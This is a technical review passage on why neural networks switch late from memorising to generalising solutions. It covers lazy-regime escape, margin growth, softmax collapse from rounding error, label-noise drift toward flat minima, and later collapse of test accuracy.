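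Moroshko and colleagues proved a condition of the same form for diagonal networks of depth D. The network starts to leave the kernel solution when −log ε, where ε is the training loss, is of the same order as α^D. If training continues forever, the bias is toward a large margin relative to the ℓ_{2/D} quasi-norm. This is the L1 norm when D = 2, and it favours sparse solutions more strongly in deeper networks.

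This condition explains how two seemingly contradictory theorems can both be true. In one, a network with a large enough α stays at the kernel solution. In the other, training for long enough leads to the late solution from any α. The theorems take their limits in different orders. If we fix a target loss, say 10⁻¹⁰, and then increase α, the network ends at the kernel solution. If we fix α and keep lowering the loss, the network eventually leaves that solution. With the square loss, a network with a large α stays near the kernel solution however long it trains.

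Wider networks would also take longer to switch, if a result from regression carries over. Woodworth and colleagues found that a diagonal network of width k behaves like a narrower one with α multiplied by √k. For D = 2, that would multiply the required −log ε by k. In simulations, Moroshko and colleagues found that even tiny networks were still between the two extremes at moderate values of α and ordinary training losses. The path between the extremes also departed from the sequence of Q solutions when the examples that determine the margin changed during training.

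Test accuracy can rise sharply without weight decay if something else controls the size of the weights. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, saw such a rise when they trained a two-layer ReLU network on modular addition without weight decay, starting from weights eight times the usual size. But they also constrained the norm of the weights during training and used AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, so the experiment does not show how quickly gradient descent alone would switch solutions.

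### A fast switch with no penalty

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* that delayed generalisation can happen within a small number of steps, even without weight decay. They trained the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network with full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss.

The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters in a space with many more dimensions than there are examples. The clusters centred at μ₁ and −μ₁ have the label +1, and those centred at μ₂ and −μ₂ have the label −1, with μ₁ and μ₂ at right angles. A small fraction of the training labels are flipped at random.

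After one step, the network classifies all n training examples correctly, including those with flipped labels, but its test accuracy is close to 50% because the classifier is approximately linear. A linear classifier through the origin gives opposite answers at μ₁ and −μ₁, which have the same label, so it gets about half of all new inputs wrong. It can still fit the training set because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, which lets the network fit each example separately.

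Over the following steps, the neurons gradually line up with the four cluster centres. Xu and colleagues proved that from about a constant times n^{0.01} steps up to √n steps, the test error is close to zero while the network still fits every training label. In their simulations, using a smaller step size relative to the starting weights delayed both the overfitting and the generalisation.

This proof shows that a switch needs no penalty, but the cause is not the drift toward a larger margin. The theorem requires steps so small that no training logit can exceed roughly n^{−3/2} during the first √n steps. The loss is therefore still very close to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, its value when the network outputs zero, even though the training accuracy is already 100%. Nearly all of the training signal remains for learning the cluster centres. The network is also not in the lazy regime that comes from large starting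 weights, since the theorem assumes that the first step is large compared with those weights.

The network still memorises the examples with flipped labels, as it did early in training, because it keeps fitting those labels and the cluster centres cannot explain them. New inputs are nearly at right angles to the memorised ones, and on them the cluster features outweigh what the network memorised. Xu and colleagues could not extend the guarantee beyond √n steps because their proof needs all the examples to contribute almost equally to the gradient, and later in training the flipped examples might have much more influence than the others.

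## What does the growth of the logits do to the early solution?

After a classifier has fitted its data, cross-entropy training continues to increase its logits, which can lower the loss without changing any prediction. For example, if a network's logits are (3, −3, −3) on an example of the first class, the loss is 0.005. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to about 10⁻⁵, and tripling them lowers it to 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the predicted class stays the same. If the example belonged to the second class, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 6 to 12, so scaling helps only after the network has fitted its data.

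Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this naïve loss minimization. They define it as any change to the weights that lowers the training loss by multiplying every logit, on every possible input, by the same factor greater than 1. Lengthening the weight vector does this in a homogeneous network, and scaling up the last layer does it in many others. When Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, the updates pointed largely along the existing weights soon after the networks had fitted the data. The cosine between the updates and the weights reached 0.9 in the output layers.

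### Why scaling slows a switch

The two-feature diagonal network shows how much the growth of its weights can slow training. We train it again on the single input (2, 1) with label +1, the exponential loss and α = 1. When its prediction on (−1, 3) flips, the cosine between the update and the weights is 0.89. Most of each step therefore lengthens the weight vector, which raises the logit and shrinks the next gradient.

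Suppose we remove the component of every update that lies along the weights. The weights then keep their initial length, so the logit on the training input cannot exceed 8, and the gradient stays large enough to keep turning the weights. The prediction flips after about 33 time units instead of 50,000.

The weights pass through the same directions in both runs because, with one training example, the length of the weights affects the size of the gradient but not its direction. Logit growth therefore delays the switch here without favouring either solution.

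With several examples, logit growth also affects where the weights end up, because larger logits concentrate the gradient on the examples with the smallest margins. Take the linear classifier trained on 100 copies of (1, 0) and one copy of (0, 1). If we hold its weight vector at a length of 12, it stops turning when w₂/w₁ is about 0.6. Its prediction on (−3, 4) changes only when this ratio exceeds 0.75, so the prediction stays the same. The weights approach the maximum-margin direction only if the logits keep growing.

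Removing the component along the weights also does little for a very lazy network. With α = 3, it moves the flip from 10⁵⁸ time units to about 10²², which is still too late to reach in practice. When this network's logit reaches 10, the cosine between the update and the weights is only 0.17. The logit grows mainly through small changes in individual weights, which scale up the early solution without lengthening the weight vector much.

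### How the correct class loses its gradient

Logit growth eventually causes a rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. Single precision (fp32) keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. Adding a positive number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸, half this gap, leaves 1 unchanged. Single-precision numbers are spaced much more finely near zero.

Standard software computes the softmax by subtracting the largest logit from all the others, exponentiating, and dividing by the sum. If the correct class t has the largest logit, the sum is 1 + e^{−m}, where

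m = z_t − log Σ_{j≠t} e^{z_j}.

The logit margin m is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits. The loss is log(1 + e^{−m}), and its gradient with respect to the correct logit is 1/(1 + e^{−m}) − 1. Once e^{−m} is so small that adding it to 1 gives exactly 1 in floating point, the computed loss and the correct logit's gradient are both exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this error softmax collapse. The gradients for the other logits stay accurate because their numerators don't require adding a tiny number to 1.

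Take the logits (9, −9, −9), with the first class correct, an example from Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The margin is 18 − ln 2 ≈ 17.3, and e^{−m} is about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, which single precision loses. The gradients should be

(−3.0, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸,

but the computed ones are

(0, 1.5, 1.5) × 10⁻⁸.

They no longer add up to zero. Training still lowers the wrong logits but no longer raises the correct one.

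Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the threshold for any format. With b significant binary digits, collapse begins at m = b·ln 2. This agrees with the thresholds that Barron and colleagues measured. If we write the two-feature classifier as a softmax over the logits f and 0, collapse leaves it with no gradient at all, so it can switch only if its prediction on (−1, 3) flips before f reaches the threshold:

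| Format | Significant digits | Collapse begins at a margin of | Largest α at which the two-feature network can switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bf16 (a 16-bit format) | 8 | 5.5 | 0.60 |
| fp32 (single precision) | 24 | 16.6 | 1.03 |
| fp64 (double precision) | 53 | 36.7 | 1.53 |

At α = 1.1, the flip needs a logit of 18.9, so in single precision the early answer is permanent.

Plain gradient descent can stall even sooner, because single precision also rounds the weights. Once the logit reaches around 13 or 14, updates to u₁ with a learning rate of 0.01 are too small to change it. Prieto and colleagues saw the same problem in a network trained on 30% of a modular addition table, and it kept them from showing grokking with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate.

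### Tests on modular arithmetic without weight decay

In most of their experiments, Prieto and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113. They used cross-entropy loss and full-batch AdamW without weight decay. They recorded how many training examples had collapsed at each point in training.

With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when collapse set in. The rise stopped later if the softmax used double precision and earlier if it used 16-bit numbers. With 40% of the table used for training, collapse came before test accuracy improved, and double precision did not fix this. Replacing Adam with gradient descent, with the learning rate divided by the size of the gradient, gave the same pattern.

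To test whether the missing gradient was responsible, they took a network that was generalising and, from epoch 6,000, multiplied the correct class's logits by zero. Test accuracy stopped improving. This only roughly imitates collapse, because it also changes the other classes' probabilities and therefore their gradients.

Their first remedy was StableMax, which replaces the exponential in the softmax with

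s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0.

Because s grows only linearly, the terms in the sum stay closer in size. Trained on 40% of the table, the same network went from chance accuracy to grokking without weight decay, while its weight norm increased. Its output weights concentrated on a few frequencies, as in networks that grok with weight decay, which suggests the late solution is similar.

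But StableMax also changes the loss. For a large margin m, the loss falls roughly like 1/m² instead of e^{−m}. Nacson and colleagues showed that linear classifiers trained on losses with such heavy tails need not approach the L2 maximum margin, and the margin grows much faster than logarithmically. The experiment shows that training without a weight penalty can reach the late solution, but it doesn't show that ordinary cross-entropy would do so without rounding errors.

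The other remedy was an optimizer called ⊥Grad, which removes the component of the gradient along the weights:

∇_⊥L = ∇L − (θ·∇L/θ·θ) θ.

A transformer trained with ⊥Grad on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long period of overfitting. This matches the two-feature calculation at α = 1. But ⊥Grad explicitly constrains the update to hold the weight norm fixed in the limit of small steps, so the run doesn't show what plain gradient descent would do.

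Controlling the size of the weights may not be enough in other networks. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to their modular addition transformer, rescaling its weights to their initial norm no longer made it generalize. The normalization made the inputs to the attention layer so large that attention was hard to train, and the network generalized only after they applied weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters.

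### Loss spikes that sometimes help

A network trained with Adam can keep changing after collapse. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with no weight decay. The network fitted its training set by about step 300, and its validation accuracy started to improve after 100,000 steps. In between, the norm of the last layer repeatedly grew fast and then levelled off, with a spike in the training loss at each change. The team called these cycles slingshots. The network's features changed little while the norm was growing but rapidly at the transitions, which often coincided with jumps in validation accuracy.

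Thilak and colleagues suspected that the spikes occurred because the weights were moving into sharply curved regions of the loss. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, instead trace the spikes to rounding. Computing the loss in double precision removed them, even with the weights still stored in single precision. Clamping the logits to rule out another numerical error, in which very small numbers become zero, did not remove them.

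Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop. The gradients for the last layer's weights normally cancel when summed over all classes, so the average of the class weight vectors stays constant. After collapse, only the wrong classes receive gradients, so the average drifts away from the mean feature vector. This pushes the mean feature vector in the opposite direction, which strengthens the drift. Both grow exponentially if the gradients on the wrong classes shrink slowly enough, and this growth makes the margins of some examples fragile.

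Meanwhile, Adam's running average of squared gradients has become tiny. When one of these examples falls back below the threshold, its correct-class gradient jumps from zero to about 10⁻⁷, and Adam divides it by this tiny average. Liu and colleagues calculated and measured an update of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per weight, compared with around 10⁻⁵ before the spike. The larger update raised the loss to roughly the level of random guessing.

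In a test of this explanation, subtracting the mean from the logit gradients so that they summed to zero again made the spikes disappear. The spikes occurred in all 20 runs on CIFAR-10 images with four architectures, but not with ResNet18, where the wrong classes' gradients shrank too fast for the loop to build up.

On modular division, test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues interpret the spikes as perturbations that move the network into a different region of the loss, possibly one with better solutions. Prieto and colleagues suggest that spikes help by preventing every example from collapsing. Barron and colleagues point to layer normalization, which makes the logits insensitive to the size of the earlier weights. Each spike enlarges those weights, which in effect unintentionally lowers the learning rate.

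### The corrected loss

Barron and colleagues changed the calculation and left the loss itself as it was. The correct class's gradient can also be written as

−e^{−m}/(1 + e^{−m}).

Here e^{−m} appears in the numerator, so it isn't lost when the denominator rounds to 1. The gradient therefore stays accurate up to a margin of about 88 in single precision. Maaz found that the first published code returned undefined gradients when all the other logits were effectively minus infinity, as happens with attention masks. Barron and colleagues corrected the code and state that the version used in their experiments never had this bug.

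The slingshots disappeared with the corrected loss. The clearest test without weight decay trained a two-layer network on a² + b² modulo 97, using Adam in single precision with ε, the small constant in its denominator, set to 10⁻¹⁶. Test accuracy was the same with both losses up to 61%. At around step 1,250, the margin reached 16.6 and a spike dropped test accuracy with standard cross-entropy to 23%. With the corrected loss, it kept rising smoothly to 85%. On a³ + b, test accuracy with standard cross-entropy fell from 60% to 21%.

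In these runs, rounding damaged a later solution that had already partly formed, while in Prieto and colleagues' run on 40% of the table, it froze the early one. The limit depends on the number format, not on which rule the network has learned, so rounding doesn't inherently favor either solution.

These runs depend on Adam for their speed. Under gradient flow on the loss e^{−w}, a single weight needs 2²⁴, or about 17 million, time units to reach the single-precision threshold. Adam reached it in about 1,250 steps because it rescales small gradients, and setting ε = 10⁻¹⁶ lets it keep doing so for longer. The rise to 85% is therefore evidence about Adam without weight decay, not about gradient descent.

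### Where the margin stops growing

With weight decay, the margin reaches an equilibrium. AdamW stops changing a weight θ_i with gradient g_i when

g_i/(|g_i| + ε) + λθ_i = 0,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. If |g_i| is much larger than ε, the first term has a size of about 1 however small the gradient becomes, so the margin keeps growing. When |g_i| falls below ε, the term shrinks to g_i/ε, and weight decay can balance it. The balance requires |g_i| ≈ ελ|θ_i|. Since the gradient is proportional to e^{−m}, the margin stops at about

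m* ≈ log(1/ε),

leaving out the smaller contributions of λ and θ_i. The learning rate cancels out.

Barron and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained on addition modulo 31 in single precision with λ = 1:

| ε | Predicted margin | Margin, corrected loss | Margin, standard loss | Test accuracy, corrected | Test accuracy, standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 100.0% | 94.3% |
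| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 | 99.0% | 96.5% |

With the usual ε = 10⁻⁸, the equilibrium is just above the single-precision threshold of 16.6, so standard cross-entropy collapses before reaching it. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the equilibrium is 16.1 and training settles without spikes. Most networks generalised with either loss, so with weight decay, collapse mainly made the switch slower and less reliable.

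Without weight decay, nothing balances the gradient term. In Barron and colleagues' runs, the margins rose past log(1/ε) and kept climbing.

### Earlier results that rounding may have shaped

Thilak and colleagues followed Power and colleagues' set-up without weight decay and found that generalisation occurred almost only alongside slingshots. Rounding may therefore have helped cause the switch in Power and colleagues' run without a penalty, or at least set its timing. Repeating the run with corrected cross-entropy would show whether test accuracy still rises.

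When Thilak and colleagues raised Adam's ε to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared and the network did not generalise within 500,000 steps. But a large ε also shrinks Adam's steps once the gradients are small, and Prieto and colleagues found that this alone can end learning before collapse begins. The network may have failed to switch solutions because its weights were barely changing, not because the slingshots were gone.

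Rounding error may also explain some reports that networks do not grok without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on MNIST digits that used cross-entropy loss and starting weights 100 times the usual size. Without weight decay, nearly every training example was collapsed from early in the run, and test accuracy stopped improving. With weight decay, the share of collapsed examples fell and test accuracy rose again. The lazy-to-rich explanation of this experiment assumes exact arithmetic, so it leaves out part of what weight decay does.

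More precise arithmetic would not necessarily make such a network switch solutions, as the two-feature network at α = 3 shows. In Prieto and colleagues' tests on deeper networks and on cross-entropy without regularization, changing the output scale affected how soon the network fitted its data, but no scale produced grokking. Either rounding or slow logit growth alone can keep the early solution in place.

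Softmax collapse cannot explain the switches that Gromov, and Kumar and colleagues, saw under the square loss, which does not use a softmax. It also cannot explain the switch that Lyu and colleagues saw under cross-entropy without weight decay, where test accuracy began to rise only at a margin of about 230. Standard cross-entropy rounds the loss to zero beyond a margin of 37 even in double precision, so they must have computed the loss in a way that avoids this error.

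## Does a late switch require cross-entropy loss?

When a network trains with cross-entropy on separable data, its weights never stop changing, whereas gradient flow on the square loss stops at an exact fit. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Yet Gromov's network and the committee machine of Kumar and colleagues both generalised late under the square loss without a regularisation penalty. The disagreement is mostly about when a network counts as having fitted its data.

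### How far a network can still move under the square loss

Take the loss L = ½Σr_i², where r_i is the error on example i, and let μ be a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the NTK matrix for the rest of training. Under gradient flow, the weights move at speed ‖∇L‖ while the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖². Each unit of distance therefore lowers the loss by ‖∇L‖, which is at least √(2μL). Adding this up until the loss reaches zero shows that the weights can move a further distance of at most

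√(2L/μ).

In the two-feature diagonal network with input (2, 1), target 2 and α = 1, μ is about 43 near the solution. Once the loss is down to 10⁻⁴, the weights can move at most another 0.002, so the early fit barely changes after that. A large late change requires either a sizeable remaining loss or a very small μ, which happens when the current features barely represent some part of the labels.

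A classifier can have perfect training accuracy and still have a sizeable loss. If the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other 96, a network that outputs 0.3 for the correct class and less than 0.1 for each of the others classifies the example correctly, but its squared error on the correct output alone is 0.49. Boursier and colleagues are right about gradient flow if "fitted" means zero training loss, but a network that has only reached perfect training accuracy can still switch solutions without any penalty.

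### Gromov's experiment, and the two losses on one task

For sums modulo p, Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task exactly, and networks trained with various optimizers, with and without regularization, reached approximately these weights. Each hidden neuron adds a wave in the first number a to a wave of the same frequency in the second number b, and squares the result. The square contains the product of the two waves, which equals a wave in a + b plus a wave in a − b. With suitable phases, the output layer cancels the unwanted waves across neurons, and the waves in a + b all peak together at the correct answer. The same kind of solution works for any function f₁(a) + f₂(b) modulo p. Networks also grokked products of two functions, but Gromov could not find a formula for the weights in that case.

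Mohamadi, Li and colleagues compared the two losses on networks of this kind in *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, and report that gradient descent without a regularizer tended to maximise the margin under both. Under the square loss, the outputs cannot grow beyond their targets. A network that fits targets of 1 and 0 exactly has a margin of 1 on every example, so its normalized margin is larger when its weights are smaller. To maximise the margin under this loss, the network therefore has to reach an exact fit with small weights while there is still error to drive training.

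They also proved that solutions with the largest margin relative to the L∞ norm generalise from about p^{5/3} examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For p = 97, that is roughly 2,000 of the 9,409 possible examples, ignoring constants too.

The later paper, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), proves that early in training, while the kernel is nearly fixed, a model that treats all the numbers symmetrically cannot reach a small error unless it is trained on a constant fraction of the table. Its analysis covers both losses, but Mohamadi and colleagues added a tiny L∞ penalty to gradient descent to imitate the implicit bias of Adam. The paper therefore explains why the early solution is poor under either loss, but not how a network trained without the penalty would move from it to a better one.

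### A force along the set of exact fits

The weights of a network that fits its data exactly can still move if the targets keep changing. In label-noise SGD (stochastic gradient descent), each step picks a random training example and adds a fresh error, +δ or −δ, to its target. These errors average to zero, but the weights still drift steadily in one direction.

The diagonal network shows where the drift comes from. Let r be the output minus the noisy target. A step of size η on the loss ½r² multiplies u_k by 1 − 2ηr·x_k and v_k by 1 + 2ηr·x_k, so it multiplies u_k v_k by

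1 − 4η²r²x_k².

The sign of r drops out, so errors in both directions shrink the product. Gradient flow would keep u_k v_k at α². Ordinary gradient descent lowers it slightly, but r vanishes after about 1/η steps, and the total reduction is only of order η. With label noise, r² stays near δ², and after T steps

u_k v_k ≈ α² exp(−4η²δ²x_k²T).

Label noise therefore acts like weight decay on this network, except that each feature has its own decay rate. With the input (2, 1), target 2, α = 1, δ = 1 and η = 0.001, the network fits the example to within 1% in about 110 steps. Its effective weights, averaged over the jitter, then change as follows:

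| Steps | w₁ | w₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 30,000 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 65,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| 500,000 | 0.06 | 1.87 |

The output on the training input stays near 2, but the output on the test input (1, −1) changes sign at about 65,000 steps. Label noise takes the network to (0, 2), whereas weight decay would have taken it to (1, 0). Both remove a feature, but label noise removes the first because that feature is twice as large as the second, so its weight shrinks four times as fast. The late solution depends on whether label noise or weight decay acts on the network, even when the data, loss and early solution are the same.

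### Why the drift leads to flat solutions

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) derives this drift for a general smooth model. The drift lowers the sharpness tr ∇²L, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. At an exact fit, the sharpness equals the average squared length of the output gradient ∇f(x_i), so a low value means that small changes to the weights hardly affect the outputs.

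The noise keeps knocking the weights off the surface of exact fits, and the gradient pulls them back. Across the surface, the weights settle into a jitter with variance ηδ²/2 in each direction. The curvature varies along the surface, so the pull has a small sideways component that survives averaging. Per step, it moves the weights by

−(η²δ²/4) ∇_T tr ∇²L,

where ∇_T is the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. Nothing pushes back in that direction, so these tiny movements add up over about 1/η² steps.

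In the two-feature example, the sharpness is about 43 at the first exact fit, 16 at (1, 0) and 8 at (0, 2). For a diagonal network with several examples, minimising the sharpness gives the exact fit with the smallest weighted L1 norm, where the weight on each feature is its mean square in the training set. If all the inputs are ±1, this is the ordinary L1 norm, and the drift is the same as that of weight decay.

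Li and colleagues trace the idea to work by Blanc and others in 2020, which followed the drift for only η^{−1.6} steps. In that time the sharpness falls by about η^{0.4}, which vanishes as η shrinks. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), Damian, Ma and Lee proved that training converges to a stationary point of the loss plus a sharpness penalty, even if it starts at an exact fit. Li and colleagues then described the whole path over 1/η² steps as η goes to zero.

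The noise has to have the right form. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2020) showed in *Shape Matters* that training with label noise can recover a sparse rule however large the starting weights are, whereas training with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction fails even when the correct rule is zero. In a diagonal network, the label noise in each weight's update is multiplied by that weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks, while Gaussian noise perturbs small weights as much as large ones.

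Ordinary minibatch noise does not help cause a late switch after an exact fit, because every example's gradient is zero. The noise persists if training examples contradict each other. Suppose the training set contains the input (2, 1) twice, with targets 1 and 3, and each step uses one of the two at random. The updates are then the same as those of label-noise SGD with target 2 and δ = 1.

### How long the sparse rule takes to appear

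Lyu and colleagues used these results to describe a switch in the diagonal network under the square loss with no weight decay. The true rule uses κ of the d features, the inputs are Gaussian, and the number of examples n is at least a constant times κ ln d but a fixed fraction below d.

Gradient flow ends at an exact fit with a large test error. As η goes to zero, label-noise SGD is still at that fit after T/η^a steps, for any a between 1 and 2, but after T/η² steps it has moved to a different exact fit. Li and colleagues proved that, for almost any starting weights, the test error of this second fit goes to zero as T grows. A lazy network trained without noise has an expected test loss of at least (1 − n/d) times the loss from predicting zero. With n = 1,000 examples and d = 10,000 features, that is 90%.

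The gap between the two times becomes clear only at very small step sizes. In the two-feature network with η = 0.001, η^{−1.5} is about 32,000 steps, half the time to the sign change. With η = 10⁻⁶, it is a billion steps, less than 2% of the 65 billion needed. Lyu and colleagues note that this switch is sharp only on a logarithmic time axis, unlike the one that weight decay causes. The theorem does not give a value of T for a particular problem.

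*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) found that, in simulations of sparse regression, label noise greatly slowed the fall in training loss but gave a much better solution after a million steps. Too much noise can stop the weights from converging. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) reports that, with label noise and 10,000 features, SGD and Adam, which reduce different measures of sharpness, both needed fewer than 1,000 examples to reach a low test loss.

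Evidence for ordinary networks is thinner. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, studied a network of m neurons in which both layers train. Each step with label noise shrinks the first-layer weights, by nearly the same calculation as for u_k v_k, and all the neurons leave the lazy regime after about

√(log m)/(σ²η²√m)

steps, where σ is the size of the noise and constants are left out. Leaving means only that each neuron has moved by more than 1/√m. For a network with 10,000 neurons, that is 1% of a neuron's typical starting length, so the formula marks the beginning of the escape. Their proof that the neurons then line up with the correct rule assumes that the weights have already become small, and uses gradient descent without noise.

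They also trained WideResNet image classifiers on 64 CIFAR-10 images with gradient descent. Without label noise, the loss followed that of the network's linear expansion. With label noise, the loss took a different path and the first layer's norm fell. On the full dataset, ResNet-18 networks trained without weight decay reached a test accuracy about 1.5 points higher when each label had a 5% to 20% chance of being wrong at each step. This fits the theory, but higher final accuracy does not show that a network left one solution for another.

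### Large steps without label noise

Finite steps produce a similar drift even with exact targets. In the smallest two-layer network, f(x) = abx, trained on the input 1 with target 1, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where η is the step size and r is the error. The weights become more balanced, and the solution therefore flatter, as long as the error is not zero.

Gradient descent can settle only where the largest curvature is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At a = 10, b = 0.1, the curvature is 100. With η = 0.01 the limit is 200, so the network can stay there. With η = 0.03 the limit is 67, so any small error grows and flips sign at each step, which shrinks a² − b² until the curvature is below the limit. The errors then die out and a² − b² stops shrinking, so the network does not continue toward the flattest solution, a = b = 1, where the curvature is 2.

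Vardi describes the same bias toward balanced layers in linear networks and matrix factorization trained with large steps. A large step size can therefore force a network out of a sharp early solution under the square loss. However, it only sets an upper limit on sharpness, while label noise keeps lowering it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill on the loss, also moved Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' WideResNets away from lazy training. SAM changes the update, so its effect does not come from gradient descent alone.

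### When cross-entropy has a minimum too

Training with cross-entropy does not drift indefinitely when the targets or the data give the loss a minimum at finite logits. Label smoothing, for example, replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones. With two classes and smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is lowest at a logit of ln 19 ≈ 2.9. With ten classes and the same smoothing, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91 ≈ 4.5.

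Label smoothing can prevent a switch. When the two-feature network trains on the input (2, 1) with label +1, its prediction on (−1, 3) flips once the training logit reaches 15.7α². With smoothing of 0.1, the logit stops at 2.9, so the flip happens only if α is below about 0.43. For larger α, gradient flow stops at the early solution, as it would under the square loss.

Contradictory labels have a similar effect. If the input (2, 1) has the label +1 in 90% of its copies and −1 in the rest, the best logit is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and full-batch training stops there. With minibatches, the gradients still vary from step to step. According to Li and colleagues, Damian, Ma and Lee's analysis also covers the logistic loss, because the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature for that loss too. The network then drifts toward the second feature alone, whereas with consistent labels the growing margin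 takes it toward the first. Mislabelled data can therefore change which solution the network switches to, as well as when it switches.

The third case is data that no weights on the initial features can separate. An example is the four points (±1, ±1), labeled +1 if the two signs agree and −1 if they differ. The best linear classifier has zero weights and a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every point. A lazy network whose features are nearly linear would stall there with a large error, which can drive feature learning just as it does under the square loss. Once the new features separate the points, the loss again has no minimum and the margin can start to grow.

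### Which mechanisms need which loss

Only the drift toward larger margins requires a loss that keeps falling as the logits grow. That loss need not be cross-entropy, since the exponential loss and StableMax also have no finite minimum. The other mechanisms need remaining error or persistent noise:

| Mechanism | Square loss | Cross-entropy without a finite minimum | Cross-entropy with a finite minimum |
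| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing from one saddle to the next | Until the error runs out | While the fit is still poor | Until training reaches the minimum |
| Escape from the lazy regime | Only while enough error remains | Eventually, but possibly far too late to observe | Only if it happens before the minimum |
| Drift toward larger margins | Stops at an exact fit | Continues at a logarithmic pace | Stops at the minimum |
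| Drift driven by label noise | Continues over about 1/η² steps | Does not apply, since random label flips create a minimum | Continues over about 1/η² steps |

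## Can a network that generalises get worse later with no penalty at work?

Lyu and colleagues observed a late loss of test accuracy, which they called misgrokking, under weight decay. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, report a similar fall without a penalty. Their network first memorised its training examples and then generalised, or grokked. When they kept training it long after that, it lost much of its test accuracy while its training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this last phase anti-grokking.

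### The long runs

Prakash and Martin trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 from each class. They multiplied the usual starting weights by 8 and used the square loss with targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They trained for 10⁷ steps on minibatches of 200, using AdamW with zero weight decay, which is the same as ordinary Adam. Training accuracy became perfect between 10⁴ and 10⁵ steps. Test accuracy peaked at around 10⁶ steps and had dropped to about 50% by the end of training, compared with 10% for random guessing.

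The control run was identical except for a weight decay of 0.01. Its test accuracy fell slightly after peaking, then stayed close to the peak for a long time.

The same two researchers then extended the experiment to transformers. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, added modular addition, and Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, added a model in the style of GPT-2:

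| | MNIST network | Modular addition | GPT-2-style model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | 3 layers of weights, 200 units wide | 1-layer transformer | 8-layer transformer |
| Training data | 1,000 digits | sums modulo 113 | about 520,000 synthetic facts |
| Loss | square | not given | not given |
| Weight decay | 0 | not given | 0.001 |
| Precision | double | not given | mixed |
| Test accuracy | falls to about 50% | from 97% to 68% on average | falls, by an amount shown only in a plot |

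The GPT-2-style model learned single facts about made-up entities and some of the facts that follow from combining two single facts. For example, if Ann works at a bakery and the bakery is in Lyon, then Ann works in Lyon. The test used combinations not in the training set.

This run had a penalty, so it cannot show what happens without one, but the penalty was weak. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Here that fraction is 10⁻⁷, so over 1.5 million steps it would shrink the weights by only 14%. In the MNIST control, the same calculation would multiply the weights by e⁻⁵⁰.

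One abstract overstates the result by describing test accuracy as collapsing "back to chance". Chance on modular addition is below 1%, and the network still answered about two thirds of the test sums correctly. Prakash and Martin report that the three phases came in the same order for every random seed they analysed, although the decline began at different steps.

### What the spectral measures detect

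Prakash and Martin looked for signs of the decline in the weights. For a layer with weight matrix W and N rows, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N and fit a power law, λ^{−α}, to the density of the largest ones. This α is unrelated to the initialization scale. A small exponent means a few very large eigenvalues stand out. In the theory they use, an exponent near 2 indicates a layer that generalises well, and one below 2 indicates overfitting.

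| Phase | Average exponent, MNIST | Average exponent, modular addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memorising | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Generalising | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| After the fall | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The exponent moved in opposite directions in the two networks when test accuracy fell. On modular addition, its value after the fall is almost the same as before the network generalised, so the exponent alone is not enough to distinguish these phases. Its timing is also unclear, because the 2025 paper reports that on MNIST the exponent drops below 2 before and during the fall in accuracy, whereas the first 2026 paper places the drop just after it.

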